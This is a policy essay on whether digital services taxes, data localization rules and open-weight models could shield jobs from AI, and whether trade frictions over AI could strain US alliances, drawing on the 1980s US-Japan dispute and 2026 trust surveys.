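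Four months earlier, in February, the Supreme Court had removed the easiest way to carry out such a threat by ruling that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. Trump had based many of his tariffs on the act, which he had used to set any rate on any country within days. Hours after the ruling, he imposed a 10% tariff on nearly all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act, but that section allows no more than 15%, and only for 150 days unless Congress extends it.

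Section 301 sets no limit on the rate or duration of tariffs, but it requires an investigation first. The USTR must consult the foreign government, invite public comments and find that the practice is unfair and harms American commerce. In the French case, the USTR took about five months to reach that finding and a year to announce the final list of tariffs. A 1930 law allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American trade, without the same formal procedure. Presidents have not used it for decades, though, and a court challenge would be likely.

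So Trump probably cannot lawfully impose a 100% tariff on all of a country's goods the day after it passes a tax. But the delay could be short, because the USTR can open an investigation while a parliament is still debating, as it did in 2020, and it already has findings against several of the older taxes. It is also using Section 301 more widely. In November 2026, it used the provision to propose tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026; Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Targets China, EU with New Tariffs Citing Overcapacity*).

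Even a doubtful threat can work when it puts far more money at risk than the tax would raise. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, roughly 90 times what Costa's tax would raise in a year. A German car maker that expects to gain nothing from the tax has a strong incentive to lobby against it.

### Who went ahead after June

Poland at first went ahead with its digital tax despite Trump's threat. A few days later, its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that work would continue, according to Trela (2026), in *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego. Jest odpowiedź na groźby Trumpa*. His ministry published the draft at the end of July, with a starting date of 1 January 2027.

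Prime Minister Donald Tusk was more cautious. In mid-August he said the government was still analysing the idea, according to Interia Biznes' *Rząd dalej zastanawia się nad podatkiem cyfrowym* (2026). In May the government had expected to adopt the bill by the end of September, according to bne IntelliNews' *Poland to advance 3% digital tax despite US criticism* (2026). President Karol Nawrocki, a Trump ally who opposes the tax, could also veto the bill.

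In late November Tusk called for an EU-level tax and said he did not share Nawrocki's fear, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Polska będzie traktowana odrębnie, temat zamknięty”. Tusk po szczycie UE* (2026). An EU tax would suit Poland because Washington would be in a dispute with 27 countries instead of one. But every member state must agree to EU tax laws, and the Commission's 2018 proposal failed because governments could not agree.

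The proposed EU digital tax has gained momentum. After leaders discussed the budget on 26 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Leaders did not settle the budget that night. They will try again in December, and the tax would return to ministers in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026).

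Belgium was also preparing a digital tax in July. France, Italy and Spain were still charging theirs in late November, and Washington cited factories, not digital taxes, as the reason for the tariffs it proposed that week. Trump's threat may have slowed Poland, but the EU has still moved closer to a digital tax than at any time since 2018. The EU's need for money explains this better than worry about AI and jobs does.

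### Promises in trade agreements

Washington has also tried to rule out these taxes in advance. In its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies in wording or in effect. In July 2025, Indonesia promised to delete its tariff lines for software and other intangible products, which it had set at zero, and to support a permanent WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions.

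The EU conceded less. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and not to adopt network fees, which would make large websites pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. It made no promise about digital services taxes. Britain's May 2025 deal left its digital services tax in place.

These clauses could limit a government's options on AI years before it faces any pressure to act. If Malaysian voters demanded a tax on foreign AI, their government would have to show that the tax did not fall mainly on American companies, which would be hard because two of the biggest sellers are in San Francisco. But the agreements may not last. Many governments signed to avoid emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court has since struck down, and Trump's statement that a 100% tariff would override any deal gives them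 less reason to comply.

### Do the taxes single out American companies?

American officials argue that these taxes, though formally neutral, discriminate against American companies because governments pick the industries those companies lead and set thresholds that exempt most local rivals. In 2019 the USTR pointed out that French politicians called their tax the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. In 2025 Trump wrote that digital taxes and regulations "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology".

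European officials reply that the taxes apply to every large company, whatever its nationality. A Polish deputy minister said his country's tax would also weigh heavily on Chinese platforms, according to money.pl's *Zwrot w sprawie podatku cyfrowego. Amerykanie schodzą z celownika* (2026). CCIA Europe calls the EU plan discriminatory, but its complaint that European retailers and media groups would also have to pay partly supports the officials' claim. The €750 million threshold is the same one used for the global minimum tax that many countries have adopted, so it is not aimed at Americans either.

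Both sides are partly right. The laws do not mention nationality, but American companies pay most of the tax because they earn most of the revenue. A tax on luxury handbags would fall mainly on French companies for the same reason. The American complaint is stronger when a law favours companies with a large local presence, as Poland's deductions do. A Polish company that pays corporate tax at home might owe nothing, while an AI company with the same sales that serves Poland entirely from California would pay 3%. Google could also use the deductions because it employs many engineers in Warsaw.

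A tax extended to AI would be harder to defend as neutral. The sellers with large revenue abroad are mostly American, and a German insurer could avoid the tax by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. The tax would therefore make American models slightly more expensive relative to Chinese ones, the kind of result Washington would cite in a Section 301 case.

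## Would keeping data and AI at home protect jobs?

Rules that keep data and AI inside a country would save few of the jobs that AI threatens, because a foreign model can do the same work from a local data centre. The rules may help prevent spying, protect privacy or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which are the reasons governments nearly always give for them.

### What each kind of rule would do

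Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. It has looser and stricter forms, and people often confuse it with privacy law or with policies that favour domestic suppliers. The table shows what each would mean for the German insurer that replaced 500 claims handlers with an American model.

| Policy | What it involves | Effect on the American model |
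|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Companies keep a copy at home but may also send the data abroad | None: the insurer already stores its claim files in Germany |
| Local processing | Computers inside the country must do the work | Moves the model to a German data centre |
| Ban on transfer | The data may not leave, and usually nobody abroad may view it | Moves the model, and keeps engineers abroad away from the files |
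| Privacy rules | Companies must protect people's data wherever it goes | Adds contracts and checks |
| Procurement preference | Public bodies favour domestic suppliers | None: the insurer is private, though the seller may lose government customers |
| Support for home-grown models | The state pays for research and computing | Adds a competitor |

The handlers lose their jobs in every row of the table. Moving the model to Germany would not cost much. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Amazon and Google charged about 10% more to customers who wanted it to run in a particular region. The same premium would add $360,000 to the insurer's bill, about 1% of what it saves by replacing the handlers.

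A strict rule that data and AI stay at home could block foreign AI in a country that has no suitable computers, and most countries have no public cloud region with GPUs. Some workers there might keep their jobs until someone built a data centre. But their employers would have to compete without tools that foreign rivals use, and many employees would probably use the tools anyway. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using AI tools their organizations had prohibited.

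Supporting domestic models would keep more of the money at home. If the insurer bought a German model of equal quality, the $3.6 million would go to a German company, but the handlers' $40 million in pay and contributions would still disappear.

### The EU's four levels

The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed in June, aims for digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country or bloc depends on. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies have more than 70%. The Commission wants the European share to reach 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

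Under the proposal, public bodies would have to match each task to one of four levels of protection. The rules would also cover AI systems that run remotely, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and the Irish law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describe the requirements, which add up from one level to the next:

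- **Level 1:** The provider has a legal base in the EU, and its servers and customers' data stay there unless the public body asks otherwise. The Commission expects about 70% of public-sector work to need only this.
- **Level 2:** Staff and technical support must also be in the EU. A foreign-owned provider must show that its home government cannot read the data or interrupt the service. About a fifth of the work would fall here.
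- **Level 3:** Staff must be EU citizens, and no foreign country or company may control the provider, though the Commission can make exceptions for countries that meet certain conditions.
- **Level 4:** There are no exceptions, and the provider must control all its software. About 1% of the work would need this.

American companies can meet level 1 fairly easily and could reach level 2 by separating their European operations. They could not reach the top two levels alone, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. They could work through a European-owned partner, as Google does with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales.

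A German benefits office could therefore use an American model hosted in Frankfurt to write its letters. For more sensitive work it would need a European-owned service, which could replace its clerks just as well. The proposal also supports AI adoption across the public and private sectors, so it may speed up the loss of office work.

The rules on staff could create some European jobs. From level 2 upwards, a cloud provider could no longer use support engineers in Bengaluru or Manila. Service exporters would lose that work, and the only people to benefit would be those who run or support cloud services for public bodies. Ireland could lose jobs because it is the European base of the largest American technology companies, which the stricter levels put at a disadvantage.

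Public bodies would also have to consider how much a bidder contributes to Europe's own cloud and AI industry when they buy innovative services. This would count for 15 points out of 120, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Those points could easily settle a close contest, even though under the draft the criterion must not be decisive. For example, a European bid that scored 84 on price and quality and 13 on European contribution would beat an American bid that scored 92 and 3, by 97 points to 95.

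None of this binds the German insurer. Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking may choose to assess their own risks, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so and to add safeguards. Insurance is not on the list of critical sectors. The chief executives of 25 European cloud companies want the EU to go further and impose ownership rules on the cloud market, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). Such rules would benefit their own companies. The European Parliament and member states still have to negotiate the law, and William Fry does not expect them to adopt it before 2027.

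### India and the Philippines

India's rules are narrower than its reputation for data localization suggests. The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, published in November 2025, let the government list kinds of personal data that certain large companies may not send abroad, if a committee first recommends the list. This power is due to start in May 2027. Since 2018 the central bank has also required payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy within about a day, so a foreign AI service could still check payments for fraud.

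The Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, considered a much broader plan that would require all data produced in the country to stay there. Business groups opposed it in a joint paper published by the European Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines (ECCP, 2025). In October 2025 American industry associations protested several such proposals in a letter to the Philippine ambassador in Washington (CCIA, *Multi Association Letter to Ambassador of the Philippines*, 2025).

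*Executive Order No. 119* (Malacañan Palace, 2026), which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed in July 2026, covers government data but not companies' own data. "Top secret" and "secret" files must stay under Philippine jurisdiction, according to the Inquirer's *Globe backs new rules on gov’t data storage*, though this includes Philippine embassies abroad. Agencies may store "confidential" files in another country with a committee's approval. Most other government data can go on any secure cloud service. Agencies have three years to comply.

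The table lists the reasons that officials gave for these measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed 2026) | Cloud and AI services for public bodies, data centres, research | More computing capacity, data sovereignty, continuity of service, public order |
| Indian data protection rules (2025) | Personal data that the government may specify | Privacy |
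| Indian payment data rule (2018) | Payment records | Access for financial supervisors |
| IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Subsidized computing and home-grown models | Innovation, technological sovereignty, new skilled jobs |
| Philippine proposal for a sovereign data storage law (by early 2025) | All data produced in the country | Security, technology transfer |
| Philippine Executive Order 119 (2026) | Government data | National security, data sovereignty |

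Employment is a stated reason only once, for India's AI programme, where it means new jobs for highly skilled people, not protection for clerks. Governments may have unstated motives, and a minister who wants to protect local firms has good reason to cite security instead, because trade rules treat it more leniently. But the design of these measures fits the stated reasons. A government that wanted to save office jobs would restrict private employers, which these measures mostly don't do.

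### When a supplier cuts off access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

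The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission published its cloud proposal nine days before the shutdown, so the shutdown did not prompt it. But the shutdown gave European politicians who already wanted more technological sovereignty an example of foreign customers losing a service overnight with no way to appeal.

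Keeping data in Europe would not have helped them, because the order applied to people, not servers. A German who used Fable 5 through a Frankfurt data centre would also have lost access. Level 2 of the EU plan would require a foreign-owned provider to prevent such interruptions, but it is hard to see how an American company could promise to ignore an American order. Only a provider outside American control, or a model already on the customer's own machines, would offer real protection.

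The shutdown also gives employers a reason to keep some staff. The insurer's model handles 1.5 million claims a year. If a similar order had stopped it for 18 days, about 74,000 claims would have piled up, with no handlers left to process them. A cautious insurer might keep a few dozen experienced people or, more cheaply, sign a contract with a second AI company.

### Bargaining power, taxes and costs

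Localization could give a government more power over foreign companies. A company with expensive data centres in a country has something to lose there, and regulators can inspect the buildings. The EU proposal also uses access to the EU market as a bargaining tool. Providers from another country can qualify for level 3 only if that country gives European cloud companies similar access to its public contracts and cannot force its providers to cut off service.

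Keeping data and AI at home would probably raise little extra tax revenue. A country can tax a foreign company's profits if the company has a fixed presence there, and servers it owns or controls can count as one. If Anthropic only rents capacity in Amazon's Frankfurt data centre, it probably has no such presence. Even if it did, tax officials would attribute little profit to a site with no sales staff or researchers.

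Data localization rules may mainly benefit other companies. The United States Council for International Business told American trade officials that Philippine localization would mostly help local conglomerates, telephone companies and Chinese cloud providers, according to Manila Bulletin's *US firms raise alarm over Philippine data localization plan* (2025). The council represents American companies that compete with these firms and gave no evidence, though it noted that Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business were expanding in the country. Washington might treat such rules as a trade barrier, as it does digital taxes.

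Economists have mostly estimated the cost of localization with trade models. In 2014 ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, estimated that localization across all sectors, along with other data rules, would reduce GDP by 0.8% in India and 1.1% in the EU. In 2025 the OECD and the World Trade Organization estimated that if every country fully restricted data flows, world GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%. They also found that removing all data rules would reduce output, because people would trust digital services less.

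These simulations model much harsher policies than those in the table and exclude any benefit from better security, and ECIPE's figures predate generative AI. The mechanism is still relevant to jobs because the costs fall on companies that handle a lot of data, such as banks and business-service firms, which employ many of the office workers whose jobs AI threatens.

A government that only wanted a guaranteed share of production could use a cheaper method. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes that importers hand in certificates for everything they import, and that exporters earn certificates they can sell. Suppose Europeans buy €100 billion of AI services a year, and the EU wants European companies to produce at least €30 billion. It would auction certificates for €70 billion of imports. Imports could then exceed exports by no more than €70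 billion, so European companies would have to produce at least €30 billion, whatever subsidies other governments paid.

The guarantee depends on measuring imports correctly, which is much easier for steel than for AI services. It would also protect companies that make AI, which do not employ the claims handlers.

### Open-weight models

An insurer that worries about foreign suppliers could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. This would satisfy every form of localization, even a ban on transfer, because the claim files would stay on those machines, and no foreign government could switch the model off.

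Open-weight models are also the most practical option for countries that cannot train their own. Gomes notes that smaller versions can run on conventional servers without GPUs, and that programs such as Ollama let people run compressed models on home computers. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than two million public models, many adapted from others.

A country that downloads models would still depend on foreign laboratories to publish new ones, and large models still need GPUs, most of which American companies design. Unless a European company took over its maintenance, a foreign open-weight model might also fail level 4 of the EU plan, which rules out software whose development foreigners effectively control.

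Open-weight models make AI harder to tax as well. If the insurer ran a free model itself, Germany would lose the VAT on the insurer's AI bill, and a digital services tax would not apply. Germany would still collect VAT on the computers and electricity, and it could still tax the insurer's higher profit.

Cheap local models could even eliminate more jobs than foreign AI services do. Hospitals, law firms and public offices that refuse to send confidential files to an American company might let a model running on their own servers read them.

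### How restrictions could hurt service exporters

Almost everything the Philippine outsourcing industry sells depends on moving data across a border. For example, an agent in Manila who fixes an American customer's broadband fault reads and adds notes to an account stored in the United States. Business groups credit open data policies with helping the industry reach 1.57 million jobs and $32.5 billion in revenue in 2022, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine IT leaders warn vs. data localization policies*.

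A law requiring all data produced in the Philippines to stay there could cover the agent's notes and call recordings, which belong to the American client. The client might then have to pay for a second set of systems in the Philippines. Contact centres earn about $20,000 a year per worker, so if those systems added 5% to the price, the client would pay $1,000 more per agent each year. In the earlier example, an AI model did the same agent's work for $2,160 a year in usage fees. In that case, a law meant to protect Filipino workers would make them more expensive without changing the price of the American model.

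Officials in both countries seem to understand this. According to Outsource Accelerator, an official at the Philippine technology department said it wanted to avoid restrictive policies that could hurt the IT-BPM industry. The 2026 order exempts private companies' data. India's data protection law exempts outsourcing firms from its transfer limits when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client.

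Data localization by the client countries is a greater danger. If the United States required its companies to keep customers' data at home, the agent in Manila could no longer open the account, but an American model on an American server could. A German rule might stop a clerk in Bengaluru from reading German insurance claims but let an American model in Frankfurt read them. The EU's level 2 would already have this effect on support work for public-sector cloud services. If the Philippines and India restricted data flows themselves, they would find it harder to object when their clients' governments did the same.

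## Do trade shocks break alliances?

The closest precedent is the trade dispute between the United States and Japan in the 1980s. American anger at Japanese cars and computer chips led to export limits and punitive tariffs, and many Americans came to see Japan as a greater threat than the Soviet Union, but the two countries' security treaty survived. A dispute over AI services would differ because the allies that might lose jobs to American AI depend on the United States for their defence, whereas in the 1980s the country that felt injured was also the protector.

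### What strain would look like

Allies complain about each other constantly, so complaints alone say little. Four signs are easier to observe:

- **Public opinion:** Fewer people in the allied country call the other a reliable partner. This can change within months and change back just as fast.
- **Votes in international bodies:** The allies vote together less often. In February 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a United Nations resolution on Ukraine that most of its European allies supported.
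- **Defence cooperation:** A government cancels exercises, limits access to bases, buys weapons elsewhere or shares less intelligence.
- **Treaty changes:** A government renegotiates or leaves the treaty. NATO members can leave with a year's notice, and the American treaties with Japan and the Philippines have similar clauses.

Defence cooperation can weaken while the treaty stays in force. France, for example, left NATO's military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance. Neither that decision nor the 2025 vote on Ukraine was about trade, so signs of strain like these should be checked for other causes before they are attributed to trade.

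### Why allies might tolerate more economic pain

Trade makes countries richer, and richer countries can afford stronger militaries. Gowa and Mansfield (2004), in *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade*, build on their earlier argument that governments take this effect into account. If trade adds $10 billion a year to a partner's income, and the partner spends 2% of its income on defence, its military gains $200 million a year. That extra military spending helps protect both countries if the partner is an ally, but the other country may have to spend more to keep up if the partner is a rival.

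The same reasoning applies to tariffs. A large country can sometimes gain from a tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. That gain comes out of the partner's income, so a tariff on an ally weakens a military that the country relies on. Allies should therefore trade more freely and tolerate more economic harm from each other than other countries do. Gowa and Mansfield found that allies did trade more in data covering 80 years from 1905, especially when the world was divided into two blocs and changing sides was difficult.

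Other researchers have not always found this effect. One explanation, from *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003), is that countries welcome a partner's growing strength when they have promised to defend it, but may not when the agreement is looser. If so, the United States and the Philippines, which have a defence treaty, should tolerate larger trade shocks from each other than the United States and India, which do not.

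The theory fits the import route fairly well. When the German insurer buys an American AI model, both countries gain income and can afford more defence. The claims handlers lose income, but the theory is about total national income, not its distribution within a country.

The lost-export route reverses the argument, because it ends trade between allies. If AI replaced every Philippine contact centre, the country would lose $16 billion a year in exports. Assuming the government collects about 15% of national income in revenue, it would lose about $2.4 billion a year, equal to some 40% of its defence budget of roughly $6 billion. In 2024 Washington promised the Philippines $500 million in military aid. The American government therefore has a security reason to care about Philippine contact centres, but the companies that replace the agents have no reason to consider it.

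### Cars and computer chips

Japan's trade surplus with the United States grew from $10 billion in 1978 to $60 billion in 1987, according to the Japan Economic Foundation. Americans accused Japan of flooding their market while keeping foreign goods out of its own. The main confrontations, from a timeline in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-JAPAN TRADE ACCORD* (1995), were these:

| Year | Dispute | What happened |
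|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Cars | Japan limits exports to the United States to 1.68 million cars a year, raised to 2.3 million in 1985 |
| 1986 | Chips | Japan agrees to stop selling chips below market prices and to help foreign suppliers win 20% of its market within five years |
| 1987 | Chips | The United States puts 100% tariffs on Japanese televisions, computers and power tools worth about $300 million |
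| 1995 | Cars | The United States threatens 100% tariffs on 13 luxury models worth $5.9 billion, then drops them when Japan agrees to open its market further |

The car limits were voluntary only in name. The Reagan administration induced Japan to restrict its own exports because it wanted to protect American carmakers without openly abandoning its free-trade rhetoric, according to *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*. The 1987 tariffs were the first American trade retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. Washington said Japanese companies were still selling chips too cheaply in other countries, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War* (1987).

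Public hostility was intense. Some Americans took hammers to Japanese cars in the street, according to the South China Morning Post's *What Japan can teach China about the American art of (trade) war*. In polls cited in The Holmes Report's *Japan Inc Meets Our Town USA* (1990), almost half of Americans called Japan their least trustworthy ally, and 68% thought its economy was a more serious threat than the Soviet military. Japanese opinion hardened too. In a 1991 survey, 80% of Japanese and 70% of Americans wanted their governments to get tougher with the other country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Favor Curbs on Japanese Imports, Poll Finds*.

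*Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), a history of American fears of Japan from 1980 to 1993, argues that forces other than trade were also vital to reviving old anti-Asian prejudices. Americans were also less consistently hostile than the headline figures suggest. They spent $93 billion on Japanese goods in 1989, up from $66 billion five years earlier. In 1992, seven in ten saw Japan as a threat, but half thought it was being unfairly blamed for a problem the United States had created, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public's Views of Japan Mixed, Contradictory* (1992).

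The anger reached defence cooperation. In 1989 members of Congress attacked a plan to develop the FS-X fighter jet with Japan because they feared that Japanese companies would use American technology to compete with American aircraft makers. The George H. W. Bush administration renegotiated the terms, and Congress then passed further conditions. Bush vetoed them, the Senate narrowly failed to override the veto, and the project went ahead.

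### Why the treaty held

Both governments feared the Soviet Union more than they resented each other. During the chip dispute, Plunk wrote in *Reagan's Message to Japan's Nakasone* about Moscow's growing military cooperation with North Korea, which could threaten Japan. Japan also relied on American protection, which gave it a strong reason to make concessions.

The United States needed Japan as well, because Japanese investors helped finance its budget deficit. Robert Hormats of Goldman Sachs said the two countries were "locked in an embrace from which there is no escape", according to Time's *Trade Face-Off*. Japan's foreign minister, Tadashi Kuranari, urged both sides to keep the chip dispute from damaging the wider relationship.

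The dispute was also smaller than the rhetoric suggested. The 1987 tariffs covered less than half a per cent of what Americans bought from Japan. A 1989 Gallup poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*, found that business and government leaders worried much less about foreign investment than the public did. Japanese carmakers opened factories in the United States, which gave their American workers a stake in good relations with Japan. By 1994 the carmakers sold more American-made cars in the United States than imported ones.

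Fear of the Soviet Union cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1995 car dispute came more than three years after the Soviet collapse. In April 1996, ten months after that dispute ended, the two governments, by then worried about North Korea and China, reaffirmed the alliance. American hostility also faded, probably in part because of Japan's long economic stagnation. The share of Americans who thought Japan's trade policy was fair rose from 22% in 1989 to 55% in 2015, according to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Pew Poll Shows Americans See Japanese as Free Traders* (2015).

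The precedent is only partly reassuring about AI. Germany could hardly force the United States to limit its AI exports, as the United States could with Japan's car exports, so a German grievance might last longer. An American AI company could build data centres in Germany, as Japanese carmakers built factories in Ohio, but data centres employ few people. But a country that depends on American troops has more to lose by ending the alliance. The Japanese public of 1991 is the better comparison, since it resented pressure from the country that protected it. Four in five wanted a tougher line, but Japan kept the treaty.

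### Import competition from a rival

Without an alliance, the same kind of economic harm can feed broader hostility. *From Tiananmen to Outsourcing* (Kuk, Seligsohn and Zhang, 2014) compared US House members' votes on bills about China, before and after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, with the damage that Chinese imports had done in each member's district.

In the 1990s, how hard trade had hit a district was unrelated to how its member of Congress voted on China, perhaps because members were more concerned about human rights. After 2003, members from harder-hit districts were more likely to vote against China, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. The timing supports an economic explanation, because Washington and Beijing were cooperating more on terrorism in those years and political tension had fallen.

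This goes further than the protectionist shift that Feigenbaum and Hall found, which was confined to trade bills, because bills on China can also deal with Taiwan, human rights or security. But House votes against China often had little effect on policy, and presidents of both parties kept trading with Beijing.

Japan and China are only two cases, and they differ in many ways besides Japan's alliance with the United States. China was a poor, one-party state with nuclear weapons, and its exports affected far more American jobs. Still, a president with an alliance to protect vetoed an attempt to let anger over trade with Japan shape a defence project.

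### Tariffs on allies in November 2026

US allies are already in a trade dispute with Washington that does not concern AI or services. On 25 November 2026 the Trump administration proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India, accusing them of "structural excess capacity". *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) explains this as factory output that subsidies keep high and that undercuts American manufacturers.

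The proposed rates mostly follow recent trade deals. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and the EU would face 15% tariffs, including existing duties, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026). Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Cambodia and Bangladesh would face 18%. India would face 17% if it reaches a trade agreement and 25% otherwise. Most Chinese goods would face 20% on top of the roughly 25% left from Trump's first term, and the new rate would double if the current truce collapses.

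By Gowa and Mansfield's reasoning, allies should get the lowest rates. China does have the highest rate, but the other rates match alliances only loosely. Thailand, a treaty ally, would pay the same rate as Cambodia, and neutral Switzerland the same as Japan. Singapore, which has no defence treaty with the United States, could pay only 10% if it concludes a deal, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

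None of these tariffs is in force, and the administration will hold a hearing on 25 January 2027. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the partners knew what was coming and that "a lot of this is baked in". Gundermann (2026), in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the tariffs will make global excess capacity harder to fix.

### How much allies trust the United States

Trust in the United States has fallen sharply in many allied countries. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. The table compares some of the answers with those from 2022. The tariff rates come from the November proposal, so they cannot have influenced the answers.

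| Country | Proposed tariff | US is a reliable partner, 2022 | US is a reliable partner, 2026 | Approve of Trump's handling of tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Not on the list | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Australia | Not on the list | 79% | 37% | 12% |
| Germany | 15% | 83% | 39% | 8% |
| South Korea | 15% | 83% | 57% | 14% |
| Japan | 15% | 76% | 59% | 15% |
| Hungary | 15% | 59% | 65% | 28% |

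Tariffs are unpopular nearly everywhere, but they cannot explain these differences. Germany and Hungary belong to the same customs union and face the same American tariffs, yet trust fell by 44 points in Germany and rose slightly in Hungary, where a Trump ally was prime minister until April. Australia faced the lowest general tariff rate in 2025, 10%, but trust fell far more there than in Japan, which faced 15%.

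Security disputes were probably at least as important. In *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, Smeltz points to Trump's demand for Greenland, his threats to annex Canada and his resentment that European allies stayed out of the war against Iran. Pew found that views of the United States worsened in some countries as the war continued. Across ten European countries, a median of 9% approved of Trump's handling of Greenland and 12% of his handling of tariffs.

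People have lost more faith in Washington than in NATO. Smeltz reports that a median of 65% across 13 countries still view NATO favourably, and 73% of Germans do. Majorities in most of the European countries polled expect relations to improve under the next American president. But Europeans also increasingly want to be able to defend themselves. In most countries in one poll, more people supported than opposed a nuclear deterrent independent of the United States.

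American commitment has weakened too. For the first time, a majority of Republicans say the United States gains little or nothing from NATO, according to *NATO Disapproval Hits Record High in New Survey as Alliance Shows Cracks (2026)*. 47% of Americans expect European allies to help if someone attacks the United States, down from 62% a year earlier.

### Separating AI from everything else

AI job losses can have played only a small part in this decline. When trust fell, employers in rich countries were mostly just hiring fewer beginners. Pew also finished its interviews before the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models in June and before Trump threatened 100% tariffs over digital taxes.

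Researchers could later detect an effect of AI with the method Autor and colleagues used for Chinese imports. Suppose trust in the United States fell by another ten points across Germany, with a drop of 16 points in cities with many insurance and bank clerks and nine points elsewhere. The seven-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of local exposure to AI, since tariffs on cars and disputes over Greenland would not hit those cities especially hard. The comparison would miss any anger that spread evenly through national news, so the total effect could be larger.

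Tariffs could also make an AI backlash more likely. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. Reminding randomly chosen respondents of American trade restrictions substantially reduced their support for free trade, and two further experiments found the same effect on support for cooperation on technology. A similar experiment in Argentina, shortly after the United States raised tariffs on Argentine goods, gave the same result.

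Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States, but this accounted for only a small part of the change. Most of it was a loss of support for trade with any country. Steinberg and Tan suggest that people who feel mistreated become less cooperative in general, or conclude that nobody follows the rules any more.

China and Argentina are not American treaty allies, and the experiments did not measure support for military cooperation. But if Germans react similarly, tariffs on their cars could make them more willing to restrict American AI before it has taken many German jobs. The tariffs could also make them more willing to restrict AI from friendly countries such as France.

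### The Philippines

The Philippines depends on American clients for much of its service income and on the United States for its defence, so it is the hardest test of whether lost jobs could damage an alliance. Filipinos start with unusually strong goodwill toward the United States. In Pew's 2026 survey, 68% had confidence in Trump, the highest share in any of the 36 countries, and 77% said the United States contributes to peace and stability. But only 56% had a favourable view of the United States, close to the lowest share Pew has recorded there. The Philippines is not on the November tariff list.

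Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte tried to move closer to China in 2016, announcing a "separation" from the United States during a visit to Beijing when he was seeking Chinese investment. In February 2020, after the United States cancelled the visa of one of his political allies, he gave notice that he would end the agreement allowing American forces to operate in the Philippines. He suspended the decision four months later and withdrew it in 2021. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023.

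The public did not follow Duterte. In 2018, two years into his presidency, 75% of Filipinos told Pew that the United States considered their country's interests, almost the same share as in 2026. In 2019, 64% named the United States as their country's top ally, a slightly larger share than in Japan, according to Axios' *Where the U.S. ranks as a top ally* (2019). China had offered investment, but its ships were also confronting Philippine vessels in the South China Sea.

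China would also be a poor replacement for lost American contracts. Few Chinese companies need English-speaking agents, and Chinese AI models could replace those agents too. Beijing could offer loans, factories or tourists, but most dismissed agents in Manila would not benefit directly.

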